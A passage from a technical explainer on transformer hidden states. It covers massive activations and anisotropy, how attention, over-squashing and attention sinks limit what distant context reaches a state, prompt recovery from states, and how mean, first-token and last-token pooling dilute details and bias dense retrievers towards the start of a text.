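2,622² + 1,547² ≈ 9.27 million

The other 1,999 tokens contribute about 4,096 × 0.3² ≈ 369 each, or 0.74 million in total. The first token accounts for 9.27 / (9.27 + 0.74) ≈ 93% of the variance, so the first principal component points almost exactly at it. The plot shows the first token as a dot about 3,000 units from a speck containing all the others. If the software scales the two axes separately, the speck becomes a vertical line. The plot captures at least 93% of the variance, which would normally indicate an excellent plot.

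Massive activations may also have affected Ethayarajh's results. Sun, Chen and colleagues found them at the first token in GPT-2. If the first token's vector dominates a sentence's average vector, intra-sentence similarity mainly measures how much the other words resemble that token.

### Current models

Massive activations also occur in newer model families. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) placed every vocabulary item at the first input position in seven Llama and Qwen models. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the items developed massive activations there. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed from their initial values during training. Items rarely developed massive activations at later positions.

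Their explanation begins with the causal mask. The first token can attend only to itself, so in each early layer attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. This turns its vector towards a particular direction s. A feed-forward layer then produces, in a few coordinates k, an output of roughly

λₖ (s · h)²

where h is the normalised state and λₖ is very large. Doubling the alignment with s quadruples the output. Because these coordinates share nearly the same s, they all become large together and in fixed proportions. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace the trigger to a single coordinate of the feed-forward layer's input, at a fixed place in each model.

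The massive values then stay in the residual stream until one of the last layers cancels them. In Qwen3 8B, they appear in layer 7 of 36 and disappear in the last two. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the token's state barely changes in between. In a plot of paths through the layers, the first token would therefore make one huge jump, stay almost still and jump back. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* argues that massive activations also help limit how much tokens mix.

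Transformers can work without extremely large activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, and the largest activation in their standard design was 3,818. Adding a normalisation step after each component reduced the maximum to 520, and adding a gate on attention that depends on the current state reduced it to about 200. Neither change made the models worse at predicting text. A model with an unusual design may therefore not need the corrections that suit LLaMA.

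High cosine similarity between unrelated states is common in current models too. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) compared models on 1,012 sentences in ten languages. Random pairs of states had an average cosine of 0.99 in Qwen3-8B, SmolLM3-3B and OPT-6.7B. Keeping 98% of the variance took two principal components in Qwen3 and SmolLM3 but 3,477 in OPT, so a cosine of 0.99 can have different causes. The states in OPT probably share a large common offset, which PCA subtracts, and vary in many directions around it. In Qwen3 and SmolLM3, the variation is concentrated in two directions. Massive activations at the first position could produce this concentration on their own, so the measurement is worth repeating without that position.

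A model's states can be useful even when they are anisotropic. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) tested Llama models with different kinds of further training. Those trained on labelled pairs of similar and dissimilar texts generally did best on tests of word meaning, although anisotropy increased with depth in the bidirectional version.

### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | What it corrects | What it may delete |
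|---|---|---|
| Dropping the first position | most massive activations | in BERT, the classification token's vector |
| Scaling to unit length | very long vectors | growth across layers and differences in length between tokens |
| Subtracting a baseline | inflated averages | nothing, but the ranking of pairs stays wrong |
| Standardising each coordinate | outlier dimensions | real differences in how much coordinates vary |
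| Removing top components | dominant directions, even if they involve many coordinates | whatever those directions represent, such as position |

In a causal model, dropping the first position loses very little, because that token's state contains no context. This may not be enough, though, because Sun, Chen and colleagues also found massive activations in Mixtral at punctuation marks and words such as "and" and "of". It is safer to list the longest vectors and see which tokens they belong to.

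Scaling every token vector to unit length stops long vectors from dominating a PCA plot, but it doesn't correct for outlier dimensions. The cosine in the 768-coordinate example is still 0.82 after scaling, because cosine doesn't depend on vector length.

The usual baseline correction subtracts μ, the average cosine between random pairs. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), which found averages above 0.90 in several Qwen models, also divides by 1 − μ. With μ = 0.90, a cosine of 0.95 becomes 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5. This makes models easier to compare but still can't correct the ranking of pairs.

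Standardising replaces each coordinate x with (x − mean) / standard deviation, which gives every coordinate the same variance. Timkey and van Schijndel compared it with other corrections by how well the resulting similarities matched human ratings of 4,577 word pairs. Standardising worked best overall and improved the match in all layers except BERT's early ones. After this correction, the last layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle ones, or better. Subtracting only the mean failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outlier dimensions also have high variance.

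The drawback is that standardising gives a coordinate containing only slight noise the same weight as one that the model uses heavily. We should also drop the massive activations before computing means and standard deviations. If we include the first token of the 2,000-token text above, the coordinate with the value 2,622 has a standard deviation of about 2,622 / √2,000 ≈ 59. Dividing by this shrinks the other tokens' values from around 0.3 to about 0.005, so the coordinate contributes almost nothing when we compare those tokens.

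Removing top components is the riskiest option for a plot, because those components may contain the pattern we want to see. Timkey and van Schijndel removed seven, following a rule of one per hundred dimensions, and the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa still matched human ratings poorly. In RoBERTa, removing only one worked better. But removing components can also reveal structure. When Holmström and colleagues removed the top two from Qwen3-8B's states, most of the information about a sentence's language was in what remained, so an ordinary PCA plot could have missed it.

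Rank correlation is an alternative that needs no reference data. It replaces each coordinate with its rank within the vector, so a value of 60 counts only as the largest of 768. If the same coordinate ranks highest in two vectors, it adds about 0.004 to their similarity. However, ranks discard how far apart the values are. In Timkey and van Schijndel's comparison, rank correlation worked in all layers but often less well than standardising.

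For long texts, the choice of reference sample matters as much as the choice of method. An opening paragraph may shift every later hidden state in the same direction, perhaps because it sets the topic. If we compute the mean from that document alone, subtracting that mean removes the shift. Standardising the versions with and without the paragraph separately also removes this difference between them. We should therefore compute means, standard deviations and components from a large set of other texts, and apply the same transformation to both versions.

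## How much distant context one hidden state carries

In a causal model, the hidden state at position 2,000 can draw on every token before it, but it may contain little from a sentence near the start of the text. Some results suggest that distant text almost vanishes from a hidden state, while others suggest that no information is ever lost, and both can be true.

### Contributions in BERT

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, ran 408 short texts through the 12-layer BERT and measured how strongly each input token affects each hidden state. Let xᵢ be the starting vector of token i and h(j, ℓ) the state at position j after layer ℓ. The derivative ∂h(j, ℓ)/∂xᵢ is a matrix that describes how a small change to xᵢ moves that state. The contribution of token i is the size of this matrix, divided by the total for all tokens:

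c(i, j, ℓ) = ‖∂h(j, ℓ)/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂h(j, ℓ)/∂xₖ‖

If a text has three tokens and the sizes are 6, 3 and 1, the contributions are 60%, 30% and 10%.

A token's median contribution to the state at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. In the first three layers, the token was always the largest single contributor to its own state. In the last two layers, another token contributed more in 30% of cases.

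Nearly nine-tenths of a typical final state's sensitivity is therefore to context. But the texts averaged just 58 tokens, and the longest had 92. Because contributions sum to one, the average contribution falls as the text gets longer, from 1.7% with 58 tokens to 0.05% with 2,000, so we can't apply the 10.7% figure to a long document.

Most of the context was also local. The nearest neighbours contributed the most at every depth, although the share from tokens more than ten places away grew in the deeper layers. Attention can reach any token in one step, so Brunner and colleagues conclude that BERT learned from its training data to draw mainly on nearby text. There were exceptions, such as the classification token at the front. The experiment didn't cover distances of hundreds of tokens, because no text was long enough.

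In another experiment, they tried to recover each input token from the hidden state at its position. They trained a linear map from states back to starting vectors, then chose the starting vector in the same text that was nearest to the map's output. In the last layer, this identified 93% of tokens. A random guess among 58 tokens would be right less than 2% of the time, though choosing among 58 is much easier than choosing among BERT's 30,000 vocabulary items. The information also changes form across layers, as a map trained on layer 1 identified fewer than 70% of the tokens in the last two layers.

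These results show that a hidden state can retain information about a token that contributes little to it. In the last layer, another token contributes more than the original in 30% of cases, but identification fails in only 7%. A distant token that contributes very little might be recoverable too.

### What attention maps leave open

An attention map shows the weight that each position gives to every other position in one head. If position 1,900 gives 5% of its attention to position 150, the share of what the head adds that comes from position 150 may be larger or smaller than 5%.

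One problem is that different weights can produce the same output. Suppose the value vectors have only one coordinate, and three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give an output of 2.

Brunner and colleagues prove that this happens whenever a text is sufficiently long. A head whose value vectors have dᵥ dimensions can have at most dᵥ independent ones. With n tokens, the alternative sets of weights that sum to one and give the same output form a space of at least

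n − dᵥ − 1

dimensions. BERT's heads have 64 dimensions. At BERT's maximum length of 512 tokens, there are at least 447 dimensions of alternatives, and a head of the same size would have at least 1,935 for a text of 2,000 tokens.

Brunner and colleagues therefore propose "effective attention", which subtracts the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output. It generally equals raw attention for texts of up to 64 tokens, but the two become less correlated as texts get longer than that. In BERT, raw attention peaks at the token that separates two sentences in the middle layers, and sharply at punctuation in layers 10 to 12. Both peaks disappear in effective attention.

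Raw weights are still meaningful because they affect how the model responds to an edit to the text, even though we can't work them out from the output. The proof holds the value vectors fixed, but an edit changes them. If the second token's value rises from 2 to 3, the output rises by 0.6 with the first set of weights but by only 0.2 with the second.

An attention map shows where a head could have taken information from, but we need other evidence to know what information it took. By layer 10, the state at position 150 mixes information from many tokens, so attention to that position is not simply attention to the word there. The position's value vector may also be close to zero, in which case even a large attention weight transfers almost nothing.

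### Over-squashing

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) distinguishes three problems that arise when networks pass information along. In over-smoothing, repeated mixing makes all the states alike. In over-squashing, too much information has to fit into a vector of fixed size, so some of it is distorted or lost. In under-reaching, the network has too few layers for a signal to arrive. This problem can affect only transformers that restrict attention to a window.

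Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, analysed over-squashing in causal models. Information from token i can reach the last position n by many routes. At each layer it either stays where it is or moves to a later position that attends to it. Their theorem limits how sensitive the final state yₙ can be to the starting vector xᵢ:

‖∂yₙ/∂xᵢ‖ ≤ C × (sum over all paths from i to n of the product of the step weights)

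C is a constant. The weight of a step is the attention weight, scaled for normalisation, plus 1 if the information stays at the same position. In a three-layer model that reads five tokens, 15 paths lead to the last position from the first token, three from the fourth and one from the last.

Being far from the end is therefore not a disadvantage in itself. We can work out a small example by hand. Take three tokens and two layers, and let every position attend equally to itself and all earlier tokens. Without the residual stream, the tokens' shares in the last state are 11/18, 5/18 and 2/18, so the first token dominates. If each layer instead takes the average of attention and the residual stream, the shares are

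32%, 24% and 44%

and the middle token has the smallest. Barbero, Banino and colleagues connect their theorem with a known U-shaped pattern, in which language models retrieve facts more reliably from the start or end of a text than from the middle. They attribute the advantage of the end to a preference for recent tokens that attention learns in training.

The theorem gives an upper limit, so a token with many paths may still have little influence. It also relies on two simplifications, treating normalisation as a constant and the attention weights as independent of the input. The second matters here because an edit can change which tokens later positions attend to. For example, if someone adds "key" to a distant sentence, a later question about a key may attend to that sentence for the first time, and the theorem does not account for this effect.

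### Representational collapse

Barbero, Banino and colleagues also prove that some pairs of texts have almost the same final state. If two texts are identical except that one repeats the last token, their final states become arbitrarily close as the texts grow, provided that all the vectors are bounded and the influence of position fades to zero with distance.

The reason is that softmax weights sum to one. Suppose a prompt consists of one other token followed by k ones, and the last position attends equally to everything. The ones receive k/(k + 1) of the weight. Adding another one changes this by

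1 / ((k + 1)(k + 2))

which is 0.0076 for k = 10 and 0.0004 for k = 50. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that many language models use, neighbouring values between 0.5 and 1 are 0.0039 apart. With 50 ones, rounding can easily erase the difference.

They measured the effect in Gemma 7B, an open Google model. When the task was to count the ones in a string of ones, the difference between the states for strings whose lengths differed by one digit was close to the limit of machine precision at a length of around 50. With random digits before the final ones, the states converged more slowly. In a copying task, a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart. In a related task, the larger Gemini 1.5 had to report the last element of a series of ones that ended in a zero. It began to answer "one" incorrectly at a length of about 300, but it did much better when the zero came first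 and it had to report the first element.

These results don't show that all long texts collapse together. The theorem needs the repeated last token, because otherwise the residual stream can keep the final states apart. The condition on position is an idealisation too, at least for rotary encoding, since a rotation doesn't shrink with distance. Barbero, Banino and colleagues give a counterexample in which the scores before softmax are 1, 0, 1, 0, … in one case and 0, 1, 0, 1, … in the other. The total difference between the two sets of attention weights is

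2(e − 1)/(e + 1) ≈ 0.92

at every even length. And the repeated token is at the end of the text, so the theorem is not directly about distant edits. What carries over is the arithmetic: when attention is spread over thousands of tokens, changing one of them changes the average very little.

### The first token as a brake

Many heads do little of this averaging because they give most of their weight to the first token, which in many models is a special marker for the beginning of the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks keep tokens from mixing too much. In one Gemma 7B head they examined, the first token had the smallest value vector, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream when it gives nearly all its weight to that token.

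This first-layer head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the first token and has almost no effect. Because heads like this transfer context only under particular conditions, an edit can have a large effect at a few positions but a small average effect over many.

If sinks limit mixing, larger models and longer training texts should produce more of them. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues measured the share of attention heads in three Llama 3.1 models that give the first token more than 80% of their attention on average. It was 46% in the 8B model, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. They also trained models of about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths. The models trained on 128-token texts had essentially no sinks and those trained on longer texts had many, although all of them predicted text about equally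 well.

They then tested mixing directly, using an encyclopaedia paragraph about Shakespeare that was just over 100 words long. In one version he is "the greatest writer in the English language", and in the other he is "the best". They ran both versions through Gemma 7B and compared the states at every position and layer. The change spread much less with the beginning marker in place than without it.

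This result is consistent with the brake, but removing the marker may disturb the model in other ways. In one of the paper's small models, which was trained with the marker always in first place, removing it raised the validation loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Gemma may also have been working badly without it.

The brake can't make attention precise in texts of any length. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues cite a proof that attention cannot stay sharp as a text grows, because there is a limit to how much the scores can differ. Suppose that one token scores 5 points more than each of the other n − 1 tokens. Its weight is

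e⁵ / (e⁵ + n − 1)

which is 60% for 100 tokens, 7% for 2,000 and 0.7% for 20,000.

### Distinct states that are very close

The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite. They prove that different prompts almost surely give different final states at the last token. They treat the squared distance between two prompts' states as a function of the model's weights. This function is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that random weights have zero probability of landing in. They therefore need to find only one set of weights that gives the two prompts different states. For prompts that first differ at position i, they choose weights that make one head at the last position attend almost entirely to i.

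However, a trained model may not have such a head. The proof requires only one possible model that produces clearly different hidden states for the prompts, and it shows that nearly all models produce at least slightly different ones. It assumes exact arithmetic and smooth activation functions, such as GELU. Someone could still build a counterexample by hand, for instance by giving two vocabulary items the same embedding.

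A hidden state with 4,096 coordinates of 16 bits each has 65,536 bits. Choosing a token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits, so there are more possible texts of 4,400 tokens than possible states, and some of those texts must share a state. Most possible texts of that length are meaningless strings, so the limit may never matter for real documents.

To look for collisions, Nikolaou and colleagues drew 100,000 prompts from web text, Wikipedia, code and a mixed collection, and compared the last-token states of every pair. The smallest distances in four models were:

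| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.005 | 0.465 | 3.975 |

The distances increase with depth, but in many models the vectors also get longer, so deeper states may not be easier to tell apart. In GPT-2, the smallest distance grew with prompt length at first, then levelled off.

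These are distances between unrelated prompts, which usually differ near the end as well as further back. In a more demanding test, the researchers took the ten prompts with the closest states and added every vocabulary item to each, which gave more than 343 billion pairs per model. Gemma 3's vocabulary forms about 34 billion pairs, so the total corresponds to comparing each prompt's continuations only with one another, and the inputs in each pair differ only in their final token. Neither test shows how far a state moves when a sentence 2,000 tokens back changes.

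Nikolaou and colleagues also reduced their models' precision by storing the weights in 4 or 8 bits. Barbero, Banino and colleagues expected lower precision to make collapse happen sooner, but in the three models that Nikolaou and colleagues compared, the smallest distance between last-layer states grew by a factor of between 1.5 and 5.2. Barbero, Banino and colleagues studied long runs of a repeated token, however, while Nikolaou and colleagues used ordinary prompts. Rounding errors that push states apart at random could also explain the larger distances.

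The theorems are compatible. In the example with the ones, the difference 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)) is never zero, as Nikolaou and colleagues would predict, but it shrinks towards zero as k grows, as Barbero, Banino and colleagues would predict.

We also learn very little about a plot from knowing that its states are distinct. Suppose we project all the states onto one line in a random direction. Two different states land on the same point only if the line is exactly perpendicular to the difference between them, which has probability zero. For any finite number of pairs, the probability that any pair overlaps is still zero. A one-dimensional plot of every possible prompt would almost surely keep all the points distinct, but it would look like a solid bar.

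The closest pair of states in Llama 3.1 8B's last layer are 0.62 apart in 4,096 dimensions. A random projection to a plane shrinks that distance to about 0.014. On a plot 100 units wide and 1,000 pixels across, the two dots are a seventh of a pixel apart.

### Recovering the text

Nikolaou and colleagues then recovered prompts from hidden states with an algorithm called SIPIT, which works from left to right. Once it has the first t − 1 tokens, it tries vocabulary items at position t until the model produces the given state for that position. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 without error. It also works with noisy states if the noise is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

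SIPIT needs the states at every position, so its success doesn't show that one state contains a readable copy of the whole text. At each step, the only unknown is the current token, and the algorithm has the state at that token, so it never has to read a distant word from a later vector. Nikolaou and colleagues say that recovery from the last state alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

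In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used a different search method on GPT-2, again with the states at all positions. They recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% with a longer and wider search. Most errors involved common function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbours, while the method recovered content words almost perfectly. A wrong token also left a mismatch at later positions, and the accumulated error was about ten orders of magnitude larger than for a correct recovery. Later states in these short prompts therefore clearly depend on each earlier token, at least when we measure them far more precisely than any plot could show.

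### Information left at earlier positions

A causal model doesn't have to carry a fact forward in every hidden state, because later positions can use attention to read the keys and values stored for earlier positions at each layer. Suppose Mara hides a key in the teapot at position 150 of a story, and 1,700 tokens about the weather separate this from a question about where the key is. The states in the weather passage need not encode the teapot. The state at the question can get that information directly from position 150 or from a nearby position that already encodes it.

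*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) states the general principle that a layer's states, taken together, can't contain information about the next token that was absent from the layer before, because the model computes them from that layer's states. The information at a single position can still increase, because attention gathers it from other positions. If we plot one position and find no trace of the teapot, the fact may still be present at another.

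One state can hold a complete history when the history is short. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) studied a small transformer trained on sequences that follow the rules for balanced brackets. There are 35 valid ways to begin such a sequence with seven brackets, and a two-dimensional projection of the final-layer states separated all of them. If the states had encoded only the number of brackets still open, they would have formed four groups. However, telling 35 cases apart takes only about 5 bits, while an arbitrary text of 2,000 tokens contains about 30,000 bits.

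In ordinary language models, some tokens seem to hold more of the preceding text than others. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) tried to reconstruct the text before a token from the token's hidden states, using random passages from Wikipedia. This worked best for prepositions, punctuation marks and determiners such as "the", and worst for nouns and adjectives. Determiners and punctuation ranked highest in every model tested, across the OPT, Phi and Llama families. The paper suggests that models may use these tokens to collect memory or overall meaning. That would fit Ethayarajh's finding that function words have some of the most variable vectors.

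Other explanations are possible. A high reconstruction error shows only that the method failed to extract the context, which a noun's state may still hold in a form that is harder to read. A full stop can also attract attention without providing any information, as shown by the peak that vanished from BERT's effective attention. To establish that a model uses a full stop to store context, we would have to change the hidden state there and see whether the model's later answer changes.

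It makes sense to include punctuation and function words in a plot of a long document, even though people often remove them as uninformative, because context may be easiest to find at those positions.

### Testing a distant edit

The most direct way to find out how much a distant sentence affects later hidden states is to change the sentence and compare those states before and after. The Shakespeare experiment is a good example to follow, but its paragraph is too short to test the effect of long-range context.

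Derivatives are less practical than edits, which require only two runs of the model. Lee describes derivatives as the most faithful measure of over-squashing but says that researchers almost never use them directly because they take too much computation. With 4,096 coordinates, the derivative for one pair of positions has 16.8 million entries, and a 2,000-token text has about two million pairs per layer. Derivatives also describe the effect of tiny changes to a vector, while replacing a word changes the vector by a large amount.

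In the story about the key, the relevant edit changes "teapot" to another hiding place. The neutral edit changes a detail in the same part of the text that is irrelevant to the question, such as when Mara had lunch. Both edits should keep the number of tokens the same, as "greatest" and "best" did, so that later tokens keep their positions. They should also change the state at the edited word by a similar amount. The rest of the text stays fixed.

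For each later position t and layer ℓ, we then compute the displacement

D(t, ℓ) = ‖h′(t, ℓ) − h(t, ℓ)‖ / s(ℓ)

where h is the state in the original text and h′ the state in the edited one. The scale s(ℓ) is the average distance between the states of random tokens at the same layer in other texts. It makes layers comparable, and a displacement of 1 means that the edit moved the state as far as the typical distance between two unrelated tokens. We should correct for outlier dimensions first, with the same transformation for both versions, or a single coordinate may determine the result.

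The quantity to plot is the excess over the neutral edit:

E(t, ℓ) = D(t, ℓ) for the relevant edit − D(t, ℓ) for the neutral edit

A heat map works well, with distance from the edit on the horizontal axis, layer on the vertical axis and the excess as the colour. Suppose the state at the question moves by 0.30 after the relevant edit and by 0.05 after the neutral one, giving an excess of 0.25. If the states in the weather passage move by 0.04 after both edits, their excess is zero, and their small movement is what any change to the text would cause.

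The heat map can show several patterns:

| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| excess at the question, none in between | the model left the fact near its source and read it later |
| excess at some punctuation marks and at the question | the model may have passed the fact on through those positions |
| excess at every later position | the edit changed something lasting, such as the topic |
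| displacement everywhere, but no excess | later states respond to any edit, whatever its relevance |
| no displacement above numerical noise | the model does not use the sentence at these positions |

To separate the first two explanations, we can block attention from the question to the edited sentence in both versions and measure again. If the excess at the question disappears, the information was coming directly from the sentence, and if it remains, the information must have reached the question through other positions. Blocking attention can disturb a model in other ways, so we should also block an unrelated sentence of the same length for comparison.

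Two checks show whether the measurement works. In a causal model, the displacement at tokens before the edit must be zero. Any difference between two runs of the same text is numerical noise, which sets the smallest displacement we can trust. 32-bit precision is best, since 16-bit rounding could hide the effect of a distant word.

We need many texts because some attention heads act only under particular conditions, so the results will vary from text to text. With a hundred stories, we can plot the median excess and the 95th percentile side by side. A low median with a high 95th percentile would mean that the fact reaches the state only in some stories.

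Even a small displacement can carry usable information if it always points the same way. Let u₁, …, u_N be the displacement vectors h′ − h at the question when the same change, from "teapot" to "drawer", occurs in N different stories. Their consistency is

R = ‖Σᵢ uᵢ‖ / Σᵢ ‖uᵢ‖

If all the vectors point in the same direction, R is 1. If they have equal lengths and random directions, R is about 1/√N, which is 0.1 for a hundred stories. A displacement of 0.02 with R = 0.8 would be better evidence that the state contains information about the hiding place than a displacement of 0.2 with R = 0.1. The neutral edit needs the same calculation, because an irrelevant word can also shift later states in a consistent direction.

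## Pooling a whole text into one vector

A dense retriever stores one pooled vector per document and ranks the documents by the cosine similarity of their vectors to the query's, because a search engine with a million documents can't compare every token of a query with every token of every document. The same vectors can also be plotted as a map of the collection, with one dot per document.

### Three ways to pool

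Let h₁, …, h_T be the hidden states of a text with T tokens, usually from the final layer. The common formulas are

mean pooling: v = (1/T) Σₜ hₜ

first-token pooling: v = h₁

last-token pooling: v = h_T

First-token pooling suits bidirectional models, last-token pooling suits causal ones, and mean pooling works with both. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) trained eight models as retrievers and chose the pooling to suit each one. They used the first token for BERT and its successor ModernBERT, the mean for Longformer (a bidirectional model for long texts), and the last token for four causal models, including GPT-2 and Qwen3.

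*Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (Stankevičius and Lukoševičius, 2025) reviews earlier work and reports that, without further training, BERT's classification token represents sentences no better than much older methods. The most popular alternative is to average the tokens' final states, and simple averages often match far more elaborate methods.

In one of their baselines, they gave every vocabulary item a random vector and averaged these over each sentence. With some post-processing, the averages came close to BERT-based vectors on tests of sentence similarity. This works because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so only shared tokens make two averages alike. If two sentences each have ten distinct tokens and share six of them, the cosine similarity of their averages is about 0.6. A plot that groups similar sentences may therefore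 reflect little more than shared words. Making the same plot with averaged random vectors is an easy way to check for this.

Mean pooling also needs care in the middle layers of causal models. In the LLaMA2-7B example with massive activations, the first token's vector had a length of about 3,000, while the others had a length of about 19. The first token adds a vector of length 6 to the mean of a 500-token text, but only 0.76 to the mean of a 4,000-token text. This vector points the same way in every text, so a PCA plot of the means could sort documents by length. Leaving out the first position prevents this.

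The last token sometimes works better than the mean. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) tried to separate rhetorical from genuine questions using hidden states from Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. They scored each text along the direction between the two groups' averages and measured AUROC, the probability that a random rhetorical question scores higher than a random genuine one. In early layers, both kinds of pooling reached about 0.60 to 0.65. In deeper layers, last-token vectors reached about 0.8 and mean vectors generally did worse. Results for the mean were especially unstable on Reddit paragraphs, and the researchers suggest that averaging dilutes the signal when there is more context. In their Twitter data, however, the question always comes after its context, which gives the last token an advantage.

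### Dilution

Suppose a passage of 20 tokens lies in a text of 4,000. Its direct weight in the mean is

20 / 4,000 = 0.5%

If rewriting the passage moves each of its 20 states by a distance δ in the same direction, the pooled vector moves by only 0.005δ.

The passage may also have affected the states of other tokens, so the full change is

Δv = (1/T) (Σ Δhₜ over the passage + Σ Δhₜ over all other tokens)

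Suppose each of the other 3,980 states moves by just 0.02δ. If these movements all point in the same direction as those of the passage, they add up to 79.6δ, four times the passage's own 20δ, and the pooled vector moves by 0.025δ in total. If they point in random directions, they add up to only about √3,980 × 0.02δ = 1.3δ and hardly matter. A passage's influence can therefore exceed its direct weight of 0.5%. In a causal model, only later tokens can pick up the passage's content, so a passage at the very end contributes only its direct weight.

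Averaging also reduces noise, and this is why pooling can be better than any single state. Suppose a feature shifts k of the T states by s along some direction, and the states otherwise vary along that direction with a standard deviation of σ. The mean shifts by ks/T and its noise is σ/√T, so the ratio of signal to noise is

k s / (σ √T)

With s = 1 and σ = 0.3, the ratio for one affected token is 3.3. Averaging the 20 tokens of the passage raises it to 15, but averaging all 4,000 tokens lowers it to about 1, so the feature is barely detectable.

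A feature such as the topic might shift every state only slightly, say with s = 0.05. The ratio is then 0.17 in a single state, which is too low to detect, but about 10.5 in the mean of 4,000 states. Real gains are smaller because neighbouring tokens have related states. A pooled vector therefore works well for finding what a text is about, but poorly for finding a detail mentioned once.

A weighted average can give rare words more influence. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius describe several ways to do this, and report that removing the most frequent tokens before averaging improves BERT's results on sentence similarity. This could make the average less useful for questions about context, because *LLM-Microscope* could reconstruct the preceding text best from function words and punctuation.

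### Why the location is lost

Addition ignores order, so the same 4,000 hidden states in any other arrangement would give the same mean. Different patterns of values can also give the same mean. If a feature's value in the mean is 0.005, it might be 1 at 20 of the tokens and 0 at the rest, 0.005 at every token, or 20 at a single token and 0 at the rest. We can't tell from v alone which of these happened. With 4,096 coordinates per state, the mean compresses about 16 million numbers into 4,096.

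The mean of contextual states can differ between "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" because the states depend on word order, whereas the mean of fixed word vectors is the same for both. Contextual states may also contain traces of their positions, so a trained classifier might guess roughly where in the text something came from, but a reader can't see this in a plot that shows the whole text as one dot.

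If we still have the token states, we can split the similarity between a query vector q and the mean into one term per token:

q · v = (1/T) Σₜ q · hₜ

A large term identifies a position whose state resembles the query, but attention may have moved that content there from another sentence. To find the source, we can remove or replace one sentence at a time, pool again, and see which change lowers the similarity most.

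### What contrastive training keeps

A model trained only to predict tokens has no reason to make its pooled vectors comparable. Embedding models therefore receive contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of matching texts together and pushes others apart. Coelho, Martins and colleagues (2024), in *Dwell in the Beginning*, use the loss

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ log [ exp(cos(sᵢ, sᵢ⁺)) / (exp(cos(sᵢ, sᵢ⁺)) + Σⱼ exp(cos(sᵢ, sᵢⱼ⁻))) ]

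where cos compares the pooled vectors, sᵢ⁺ is the text that matches sᵢ, and the sᵢⱼ⁻ are texts that don't match it. Suppose the matching text has a similarity of 0.8 and two others have 0.2 and 0.1. The fraction is 2.23 / (2.23 + 1.22 + 1.11) = 0.49 and the loss is 0.72. Raising the first similarity to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.67.

In the first round of this training, the matching texts are two random spans from the same document, each covering 10% to 50% of it, and the non-matching texts come from other documents. The loss rewards encoding what the two spans share and other documents lack, such as the topic or a recurring name. A detail that occurs in only one span doesn't help to match them, so training does little to preserve it in the vector. If the documents in a batch cover very different topics, the topic alone may be enough to match the spans.

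A second round of training usually uses real queries paired with relevant documents, so the model learns to keep the information people search for. But as Yu and colleagues point out, this kind of loss rewards any feature that separates matches from non-matches. If the answers in the training data are mostly near the beginning of the documents, the model can lower the loss by favouring that part.

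### Bias towards the beginning

Coelho and colleagues traced the bias through each stage of training. They adapted T5, a model with a bidirectional encoder and a decoder, to read 2,048 tokens, and used the state of a single decoder token as the pooled vector. After training on 8 billion tokens to fill in missing words, the model did so about equally well in all parts of a text. They also cut documents into ten equal pieces and found that, at this stage, each piece's vector was roughly as similar to the whole document's vector as any other's.

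After the contrastive round with random spans, the similarity fell from the beginning of the document onwards, both with mean pooling and with the decoder token. The spans came uniformly from the whole document, so the sampling didn't favour the opening. Coelho and colleagues suspect that the model adapted to web pages, which often put the most representative content first. Another possible cause is that each span is at most half the input, so this round never trains the model to embed a text that fills its window.

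Training on queries from MS MARCO, a large collection of web searches and documents, made the bias worse. In 75,000 of its training documents, the relevant passage starts early, at a median of 746 characters. For 1,130 queries, Coelho and colleagues moved the relevant passage to ten different places in its document. Retrieval improved when the passage came first and got worse when it was anywhere else. A retriever based on LLaMA-2 behaved the same way.

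Edits at the start of a text also move its vector further than edits at the end. In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) inserted meaningless "Lorem ipsum" text into documents and compared the vectors before and after. They report that an insertion at the beginning lowered the similarity by up to 12.3% more than one at the end, but their detailed results include a larger gap. For models with rotary positions, the similarity was 0.819 after an insertion at the beginning and 0.968 after one at the end, a difference of 15.4%. For models that use ALiBi, which adjusts attention scores by distance, the gap was only 1.8%. Removing half of a document's sentences from the beginning gave a median similarity 10.6% lower than removing them from the end.

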